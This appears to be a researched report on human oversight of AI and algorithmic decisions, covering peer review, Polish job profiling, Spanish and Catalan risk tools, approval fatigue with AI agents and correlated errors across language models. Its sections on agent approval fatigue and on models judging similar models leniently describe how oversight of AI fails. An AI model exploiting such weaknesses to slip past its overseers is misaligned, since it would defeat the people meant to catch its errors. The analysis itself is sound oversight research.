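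Machine-written reviews suggest that similar texts can come with different verdicts. The scores from Baumann and colleagues' AI agents correlated at 0.49 with each other, close to the correlation of about 0.46 between two human reviewers at NeurIPS in 2014, which can be calculated from the score variances that Cortes and Lawrence reported. The agents' scores correlated at only 0.15 with the human scores and were much higher, averaging 7.3 for one model and 6.1 for the other, against 4.3 for people. A reviewer who copied an agent's score as well as its text would therefore probably be too generous.

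### Help for thin reviews

Many reviews were poor before anyone used a language model. Authors complain of reviews that contain little more than "not novel", which add almost nothing to a panel even when the opinion is independent.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested whether AI feedback could help reviewers write better reviews. At ICLR 2025, they randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 privately pointed out vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could ignore this feedback. The system was designed not to propose new criticisms, so it gave reviewers of the same paper little reason to converge on the same points.

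Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though Thakkar and colleagues had picked these cases from reviews whose writers had followed most of the advice. Neither average scores nor acceptance rates changed significantly. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with eligible reviews and 30.8% for the others. As at ICML, these averages do not measure agreement between reviewers. Because the groups were random, one could test agreement by comparing the spread of scores on papers where every reviewer was eligible with the spread on papers where none was.

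The ICML results offer weaker support. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points better on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Length accounted for about half of the rating difference, which disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared reviewers of the same paper.

Newer models may write better reviews. King and Worthington (*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, 2026) found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. The AAAI 2026 conference gave each paper one labelled AI review. In a survey from the conference, cited by Baumann and colleagues, respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. At *Organization Science*, reviews written with AI were harder to read and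 focused less on data.

If a reviewer who found two problems alone finds six with a model, the panel learns of four more, unless a colleague's model has already found them. The gain is probably larger in parts of a paper that people seldom read. Gusev cites research showing that AI reviewers draw more than half of their criticisms from appendices, which ICML does not require its reviewers to read.

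Nearly all reviewers working without AI can also miss the same error. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find some flaws of this kind. When nearly everyone overlooks an error, a model that catches it improves the panel's assessment even if it gives every reviewer the same comment.

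## How often do people overrule the system, and do overrides keep them independent?

An *override* is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Public offices often have a record of overrides because an official who disagrees with the computer must change its result on the screen, whereas a peer reviewer who ignores a language model's comment usually leaves no record. Governments that keep a *human in the loop*, meaning that a system advises and a person makes or approves the final decision, usually rely on overrides to catch the system's mistakes. Officials using three such systems in Poland and Spain changed the result in about 5% of cases or fewer.

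### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It added up points for 24 answers. Eight of them, such as the person's age and time out of work, came from the job centre's records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which shut them out of most kinds of help, and they had no right to appeal.

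Counsellors could change the profile but rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed it in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once. These figures are compatible because there was one counsellor for every 234 unemployed people in 2014, so a counsellor who profiled each of them once would have changed one or two profiles on average.

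Trust in the program probably doesn't explain the low rate. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their everyday work, though GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the figure as 44% of staff. The program also didn't deserve much trust. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that its data were unreliable and that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own prior assumptions.

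The 0.58% also leaves out decisions counsellors made before the program produced a profile. The program's list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she suspected employers were rejecting someone for having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The unemployed could not correct these choices, because they never saw which answers the counsellor had ticked.

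American pretrial officers, who prepare the risk scores that judges see at bail hearings, have similar freedom. In *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), 74 people, most of them pretrial staff, described how they worked. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides the recommendation must justify it to the court in writing. But many officers admitted to influencing the inputs or outputs informally, sometimes without leaving a record in the computer. A judge who then seems to follow the system's recommendation may be following the officer's judgment.

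### Spanish police and Catalan prisons

VioGén helps Spanish police decide how much protection a woman needs after she reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer ticks items on a form, and a formula turns them into a risk level that determines the protection, from occasional discreet checks to guarding her home. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and the New York Times, as reported in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), give the same figure. All three may rest on the same study, so their agreement adds little certainty. The figure also predates the protocol that Spain's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025) issued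 that January.

Much of the 95% could be genuine agreement. Martínez Garay and her team found in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025) that the great majority of women whom VioGén rates as low-risk suffer no further assault, so an officer who considered each of those cases carefully would usually choose the same rating. VioGén is less accurate for cases it rates high or extreme. Many of these have no later assault, although police protection probably prevented some assaults.

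In 2018 a woman in Castellón reported threats from her husband, and said he had slapped one of their daughters and broken the other's buggy. VioGén rated the risk as low. Partly because of that rating, a judge refused to stop him from seeing the children, and seven months later he killed both girls. VioGén did not begin to flag cases with children at risk until March 2019. An officer who gave weight to the slap could have raised the level for a reason the formula was not designed to handle. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a police chief inspector says the calculation is usually adequate but does fail.

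RisCanvi, the system in Catalan prisons, estimates the risk of a prisoner reoffending and other outcomes. Euronews (2024) reports that its conclusions go into the report a judge receives when a prisoner applies for parole. Before that, staff called validators decide whether the computed level fits the data their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a justice department official says the two match "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is an estimate from an interview, so it is weaker evidence than the Polish count.

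Validators who change so few levels can't correct many mistakes. A 2014 evaluation found that RisCanvi had given a medium or high level to 77% of the prisoners who reoffended and 43% of those who did not. About 82% of the prisoners with these levels did not reoffend, which implies that about 11% of all the prisoners reoffended. Among 1,000 prisoners, RisCanvi would therefore have flagged about 383 who did not reoffend and missed 25 who did. Validators who changed 50 levels could have corrected at most 50 of these 408 cases. Many of the 408 were not avoidable mistakes, though, because a prisoner with a 20% chance of reoffending is a real risk but will probably not reoffend. Catalonia has since changed the cutoffs to reduce false alarms.

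### What an override rate cannot show

An official who accepts the system's result may be deferring to it or may have reached the same view alone. A researcher can tell which only by knowing what the official would have decided without the system. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, finds it about as accurate as human experts but more lenient. If experts working alone are harsher, some of the 95% match probably comes from validators moving towards the tool. Professionals who judge the same case separately also rarely agree that often. The two NeurIPS committees, for example, reached the same recommendation on 77% of papers. But the validators start from the same data as the formula, so they would agree with it somewhat more often even if they thought independently.

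A high override rate is no better as evidence of independence. Overrides may be close to random, as when officials overrule the system on a bad day or because of a case they saw in the news. They may also all lean one way. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas Foundation both describe the VioGén override as a power to raise the risk level, so it can't correct a rating that is too high. If every officer in a station raised every "low" to "medium", the override rate would be very high, but the decisions would still follow entirely from the formula, as if the cutoff had been moved. The officers would also all make the same mistakes.

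### A test for useful overrides

An override is useful if it draws on information the system lacks and improves the decision. Suppose two benefit offices each handle 1,000 applications with the same program, which recommends whether to grant the benefit and is right in 850 cases in each office. Staff in office A overrule it mostly when a phone call or a visit turns up a fact missing from the file. Staff in office B overrule it on impulse, and are no more likely to do so when it is wrong.

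| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 70 | 15 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 30 | 85 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 890 | 780 |

Both offices would report an override rate of 10%. Office A catches 70 of the program's 150 mistakes and introduces 30 of its own. Office B catches 15, the number expected if it chose cases at random, and would make fewer mistakes if it never overrode the program. On a yes-or-no question, overrides increase the number of correct decisions only if more than half of them fall on wrong recommendations.

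That threshold assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, which isn't true for VioGén. If leaving a woman in danger without protection is ten times as bad as protecting one who was safe, raising the level is worthwhile whenever the chance that she is in danger is above 1 in 11. An officer's overrides could then improve decisions overall even if most of them proved unnecessary.

Both parts of the test are needed. An office can improve its decisions without new information, for example by always overruling a program whose cutoff is too strict, but it won't catch errors specific to individual cases. New information can also make decisions worse. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges had facts the algorithm did not use, yet their overrides did worse than the algorithm. By contrast, Riley cites child welfare research in which caseworkers' overrides may have reduced racial disparities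 and improved accuracy. Whether overrides help seems to depend on the task and on who makes them.

Offices seldom have the figures to apply the test. If police guard a woman's home after raising her risk level and nobody attacks her, they can't tell whether the guard kept her safe or she was never in danger. Offices can still record the reason for each override and check whether the form already covered it. If nearly all the reasons repeat items on the form, the overrides probably add little.

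### Why officials seldom override

In December 2014, the average Polish profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor could learn little in that time beyond the answers to the form's questions, so even one who wanted to correct the program would rarely have had grounds to do so.

Polish counsellors had to type a justification if they changed a profile, but not if they accepted it. If that took five minutes, it would have doubled the length of the case. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect the changes. But Riley found that officers who wanted to avoid the formal procedure had other ways to influence the score. A written reason is also the best evidence of whether an override drew on new information, so dropping the requirement would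 make overrides easier to make but harder to evaluate. An office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where officials agree with the system, so that agreeing would save them less work.

Polish staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, according to AlgorithmWatch. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues that Spanish officials follow the official result because it shields them from blame, the same motive Albright saw among Kentucky's judges. He bases this on documents and theories of bureaucracy, and did not measure officials' fear of blame.

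But fear of blame can also lead people to overrule the system. A police officer who leaves VioGén's risk level at "low" and then learns that the woman is dead may raise the next few levels whatever the form indicates. This would increase the number of overrides without making them more useful.

### What European law expects

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in policing, justice and public services. The people overseeing them must be able to interpret the output, watch for anomalies, and disregard, override or reverse the result. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

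Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

It is uncertain whether the Act's rules will apply to VioGén and RisCanvi. Martínez Garay and her team read the Act's definition of AI as covering only systems that can adapt after deployment, which would exclude both tools in their present form. Castillo Ocaranza says the Act classes RisCanvi as high-risk. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt, which suggests that adapting is not a requirement. But the Act also excludes some simple software that only follows rules written by people, and a formula that adds up weighted answers is a borderline case.

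The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a person's signature can take a decision outside the restriction. AlgorithmWatch reports that a prisoner in Catalonia would find it very hard to appeal against RisCanvi's result, because judges consider that the prison administration made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. A 95% acceptance rate could therefore matter in court as evidence of heavy reliance.

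### Can people do what the rules ask?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He found no empirical evidence that requiring a human overseer improves decisions. He also thought the requirement could do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and escape responsibility for the damage by pointing to the official who approves each result. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take up his argument in *Humanwashing* and compare this use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing.

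They also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI was more accurate than the person. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes, but this does not follow. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 80%, and the two together 78%. If an improved AI is right 90% of the time and the pair 84%, the pair's shortfall against the AI grows from 2 points to 6, but its decisions are better. The review does support Green on a narrower point, that a person who can overrule a more accurate system often makes its results worse.

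A defender of oversight rules can answer that officials fail largely because of conditions their employers control. Polish counsellors each had hundreds of clients, a few minutes per interview and a warning against disagreeing with the system. Elsewhere, some people do correct machines, as the best of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did. Without a human, no one could notice that an applicant is homeless when the form has no box for it.

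This answer counters the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but most of Green's objection to the rules still applies. Telling officials about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. A written guide and a video did not get the French pathologists to use their software's confidence scores, and Martínez Cristóbal doubts that Spanish offices have the staff, technical knowledge or willingness to back an official who contradicts an expensive system. A rule could meet Green's objection if it required each authority to show that its own officials catch the system's errors. The override rate alone would not show this, because offices A and B would report the same rate.

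### Approving what an AI agent does

The officials in these examples check one result at a time. An *AI agent*, a program usually built on a language model, carries out many steps towards a goal, such as editing files or making payments, without a person directing each one, though it may stop to ask the user's permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this arrangement wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other researchers' studies of agents, chatbots and older kinds of automation.

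People who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to them. If an agent asks permission 200 times in a day and two of the requests would cause damage, a user who refuses two at random has a 1% chance of stopping each harmful one. To do better, the user has to understand the agent's plan, what it has already done and what each step could lead to, while the agent produces information faster than anyone can read it.

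Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers, who often treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Checking an agent against its own plan fails the first part of the test for a useful override, because the plan gives the user no information that the agent lacks. A user who relies on the plan may catch a step that departs from it, but not a mistake in the plan itself.

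The user's own knowledge may also fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues see early evidence of the same effect in people who use AI for long periods. If they are right, giving overseers more time and protecting them from blame will help less each year, because overseers will have less knowledge to add to the system's. Careless approvals could also affect the agents, since developers train models on human feedback and may end up rewarding whatever tired users approve.

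Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers make agents pause at important points and help users catch up on what is happening. They want organisations to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and have them keep practising their skills. All of this takes time, and developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, so they have little commercial reason to build in the pauses.

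## Does likeness spread from one check to several?

When an official approves a wrong result, someone else can sometimes still catch it. If a caseworker wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person may be able to appeal to a judge, hire a lawyer or tell a journalist. Each of these works for a separate body and can act as a check on the caseworker. But if they and the caseworker all consult the same AI, or AIs that make the same mistakes, an error that gets past the caseworker may get past them too.

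### The chance that both miss an error

Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit and a caseworker wrongly refuses 100 of them. All 100 appeal. The appeal judge is no better than the caseworker and, reading all 1,000 files, would also have refused 100. The number who end up without the benefit depends on how far the two sets of mistakes overlap. If p is each one's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

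chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both people would miss if their errors were unrelated. The second is the covariance of their results. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each person's results have a variance of p(1 − p), and the covariance is ρ times that.

When the caseworker and the judge each have an error rate p of 10%, both are wrong on 1% of files if the correlation ρ between their errors is 0, on 3.7% if it is 0.3 and on 6.4% if it is 0.6. The judge therefore corrects 90 of every 100 mistakes the caseworker makes in the first case, 63 in the second and 36 in the third, despite being equally accurate in all three.

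Now suppose both of them get the same AI advice, which cuts each one's miss rate from 10% to 6% but raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance that both miss is 0.0036 + 0.6 × 0.0564, or about 3.7%, the same as before. The caseworker wrongly refuses 40 fewer people, but the judge corrects only about 23 of the remaining 60 mistakes, so about 37 people still lose the benefit.

For other miss rates, the table gives the correlation at which the advice makes no difference to the pair.

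| Each one's miss rate with advice | Correlation at which both still miss 3.7% | Share of the caseworker's mistakes that the judge corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no improvement) | 0.30 | 63% |
| 8% | 0.42 | 54% |
| 6% | 0.59 | 38% |
| 5% | 0.73 | 26% |

If advice brings each person's miss rate below 3.7%, it cannot make the pair's result worse, because two people can't both miss a case more often than either one does. Advice also looks better when few people appeal, since most of the gain comes from the caseworker's first decision. If only half of those refused appeal, about 69 people lose the benefit without the advice and about 49 with it.

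With three bodies, the correlation between each pair does not determine how many errors get past all of them. Suppose each body misses 100 of the 1,000 files and each pair shares 37 misses. If every pair shares the same 37, the third body corrects none of the errors that got past the first two. If the three pairs share entirely different files, it corrects all of them. Shared advice pushes the bodies towards the first case, because it can mislead all three about the same files.

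### Do separate bodies get the same advice?

Successive decision-makers often receive the same official risk score because it is passed on with the case file. RisCanvi's score reaches the parole judge this way, and VioGén's reached the judge in the Castellón case.

With language models, people choose their own tools, so the overlap depends on what each profession uses. In December 2025, researchers surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 replied. According to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that only 5.4% used AI daily and 17% weekly. Judges who use AI may have been more likely to reply. If none of the judges who didn't reply had used it,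 only 14% of the whole sample would be users.

The most common tool was Westlaw's AI research service, which 38% of the judges had used, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. About 29% had used ChatGPT, and nearly 21% had used CoCounsel, a legal assistant from the company that owns Westlaw. The judges mostly used the tools for legal research, and fewer than 5% used them to inform or make decisions. But research and the questions a judge asks can also shape a decision. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes judges using AI to draft jury instructions and questions for hearings, and one who used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

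Lawyers use some of the same products. In the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62% of lawyers reported using AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT, or about 39% of all the lawyers, and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel. If judges and lawyers chose their tools independently, there would be about an 11% chance that a randomly chosen Texas lawyer and federal judge both used ChatGPT. The chance that both had asked it about the same case would be lower.

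*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites an official survey of 3,152 judicial employees in Colombia. About one in three had used AI, most often ChatGPT. These surveys cover courts and lawyers, so they do not show whether the official who made the original decision, or a journalist looking into it, would consult the same tools. They also record products rather than models, and two products may run on the same underlying model.

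Two people using the same tool may get different advice. A lawyer asks for arguments that favour the client, and a judge asks what the law is. The answers they get are most likely to match on a narrow point, such as which statute applies, and an error there could decide the case.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If the caseworker uses one company's model and the judge another's, their advice could still contain the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two existing sets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per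 question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company were somewhat more alike. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies. The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at the level expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions will both be right on 64% of them and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80% of the questions, their score is (80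 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that when models marked other models' written answers, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. An appeal judge who asks a model to check a decision may therefore be falsely reassured if the caseworker wrote it with a similar model.

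Both of these studies used models that are now old, but more recent ones also share errors. Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, without access to the internet. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of the shared failures came from the test itself, such as questions about a document the models had not seen. But the same thing could happen in practice if a caseworker and a judge both asked about a document without uploading it.

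Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation that the two-check formula needs, but for AI models instead of people. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one. They were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The formula gives nearly the same ratio, since with p at 8% and ρ at 0.56, two models both err on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if independent.

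The estimate is rough because each model made only about 30 errors, and the margin of error on the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.68. Any mistakes in the reference answers would also raise the correlation, since accurate models would all be marked wrong together. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the models were right only 71% of the time, the correlation was similar, at 0.60.

Switching to another leading company's model made little difference to how closely errors matched. Among six leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 between two from Google. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that small models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those from different families. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of a leading model and a small, freely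 downloadable one correlated at just 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

The effect on people depends on how often they follow the advice. Suppose the caseworker and the judge each miss 10% of errors alone, with a correlation of 0.3. Each then follows a model on a random half of the cases. The models miss 8% of errors, and their misses correlate with each person's at 0.3. If the two people use the same model, they both miss 4.5% of errors, up from 3.7% without AI. If they use two models whose misses correlate at 0.56, they both miss 3.7%. In this example, using different models avoids the harm, but the pair gains nothing from AI even though each person's miss rate falls from 10% to 9%.

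### Less variety than people

People also share mistakes, and they probably choose many of the same tempting wrong options that models do. Neither Kim, Garg and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues had people answer the multiple-choice questions they gave to models. Most comparisons between models and people use questions that have no right answer.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), texts from 245 of 253 pairs of models were more alike than texts by different people. All eight exceptions involved very small models that wrote gibberish in languages other than English. In *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, Dolan (2026) reports that in Wenger and Kenett's study, a single chatbot's answers were about as original as an average person's, or slightly more so. The lack of variety appeared only when the researchers compared chatbots with one another.

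Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked questions closer to those courts decide. Many legal rules depend on what is reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The researchers put 25 such questions to 26 models, and about 250 people gave their own views. The models' typical answers were mostly within the range of the people's, but the models usually varied less than the people did. Nearly all the models said the landlord should give 24 hours' notice.

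On some questions the models also tended to lean towards the government and companies, as the middle answers to four of the questions illustrate.

| What is reasonable? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
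| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

The models did not always agree, and on detention their answers varied more than people's. They may also have been recalling the 90-day period that American law sets for removing someone after a final order. Patel and colleagues note that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. If an immigration officer, a lawyer and a judge each asked a model how long is reasonable, all three could start from a longer period than the public would accept. A check on government power is weaker if the bodies that should apply it judge what is reasonable using sources that lean towards the government.

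### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Even if each body reasonably adopts a tool that makes it more accurate, the bodies together might do worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can happen when two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a program that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

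When both firms use the program, the second to hire has to take the program's second choice. If it made its own ranking, it would judge the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has two posts to fill. It could hire the top two from today's ranking, or hire one, meet again tomorrow and rank the others again.

Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a firm. A firm's own ranking can put them in any order, but each pair in the wrong order halves its probability. For the program's ranking, each such pair divides it by 2.2. The firm then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the program does so 60% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is as follows.

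| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| Firm uses the program | 2.282 | 2.239 |

A firm does better with the program whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 2.239 each. If neither had adopted it, each would have got 2.241. The loss is only about 0.1%, and it disappears if the program is good enough. If the program put the best candidate first 64% of the time, each firm would get 2.269.

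The theorem covers any level of accuracy that firms reach by themselves. There is always a more accurate program that both firms will adopt to their joint disadvantage, provided that two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

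Both conditions always hold for the kind of ranking error in the example, but they fail for others. Under one standard model of ranking, in which a firm in effect draws candidates one at a time, with better ones more likely to be drawn, sharing a ranking does no harm. In one case with 15 candidates, the second firm did better by sharing the first firm's ranking than by using an independent one of the same accuracy.

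Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and say that a shared algorithm is not always harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that such advice does not seem to be a grave risk there.

Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated hiring with language models that scored real CVs. Firms that all used the same randomly chosen model hired the least suitable people. Firms that used the latest models from five companies hired the most suitable, although those models made more similar errors than a random mix of models. In this test, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who got a job did better when every firm used the same model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose between them.

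The same researchers also counted the applicants whom every firm rejected, a situation closer to that of the caseworker and the judge. In their simulation, twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly assigned model. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the models' choices had been unrelated. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all the rejections were errors.

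An appeal judge does not compete with a caseworker for candidates, so the theorem does not apply directly to them. But the incentives are similar, because each body evaluates a tool by its own accuracy and nobody is responsible for their combined errors. If the correlation in the earlier example rose to 0.7 instead of 0.6, the agency and the court could each truthfully report 40% fewer mistakes, while the share of cases that both got wrong rose from 3.7% to 4.3%.

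### How separate bodies differ from two colleagues

A caseworker and an appeal judge differ more than two radiologists reading the same scan. The judge may hear from the applicant and be able to order the agency to produce documents. A lawyer has a client who gains if the lawyer finds a mistake. A journalist can compare the case with others the agency has refused, but cannot reverse the decision. These differences in evidence, powers and incentives should keep ρ down, even when everyone consults the same model. They matter less when the judge decides from the papers alone.

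Separate bodies also share errors without any AI. An appeal judge often works from the file that the agency compiled. If a form has no box for homelessness, like the one in the Polish job centres, anyone who reads only the form won't learn that a person is homeless. A model that reads the same form doesn't add to this gap, though its confident summary may make readers less likely to ask about homelessness.

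AI could also make the bodies' errors less alike. If caseworkers and judges both skim long files, a model that reads every page may find a document they would both have missed, much as GPT-4 could find some flaws of the kind that peer reviewers missed. A lawyer could also use a model to look for faults in a decision that an official made without AI. Shared advice increases the number of errors that get past everyone only if the errors it introduces, or leads people to stop catching, outnumber the shared errors it removes.

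The studies of bail judges, radiologists, job counsellors and peer reviewers each covered one kind of job. In none of them were two bodies with different jobs given advice and their errors compared on the same cases, so the studies can't be used to estimate ρ for a caseworker and an appeal judge, with or without AI. Appeal records alone would not be enough either, because a judge sees only the refusals that somebody contested, and a case that both the caseworker and the judge got wrong looks the same in the records as one that both got right.

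## Which ways of giving advice keep judgments separate?

An agency can decide when its own staff see advice and what to do with the judgments they make without it, though it cannot choose which model an appeal judge consults. Researchers have compared several arrangements. A judgment counts as separate if the person formed it without seeing the advice. Separate judgments can still share errors, as when three radiologists working without AI missed the same five tuberculosis patients.

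### Two answers and a tiebreaker

Usually the AI advises and the person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an alternative for yes-or-no questions called the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. One person and the AI judge the case, neither seeing the other's answer.
2. If the answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person judges the case without advice, and that answer is final.

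This amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when the first person and the AI disagree. Suppose people are right on 70% of cases and the AI on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Both people are right on 49% of cases, and exactly one of them is right along with the AI on another 33.6%, so the tree is right on 82.6%. That is better than the AI alone or a majority vote among three people, which would be right on 78.4%. The first person and the AI disagree on 38% of cases, so the tree uses an average of 1.38 people per case. Three people who vote in turn and stop once two agree would use an average of 2.42.

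An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with such a vote on six sets of existing judgments about skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and rearrest. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and used 28–44% fewer human judgments. It works best when the AI is about as accurate as the people and its answers differ from theirs more than theirs differ from one another's. If everybody's answers are nearly identical, the tree cannot beat both the AI and the vote.

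To compare the tree with ordinary advice, Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten published data sets with more than 41,000 judgments from participants including dermatologists, doctors performing colonoscopies and online volunteers. They paired people who had judged the same case without advice, worked out what the tree would have decided, and compared that with the decisions people made with advice. The tree was more accurate by 4.45 points overall, and by 0.2 to 6.6 points in each data set. In four of the ten, the margin of error included zero.

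Most of the gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed, which made up about a third of all cases. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 cases.

| Case | Number | Right when people see the advice | Right when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| All disagreements | 340 | 175 | 210 |

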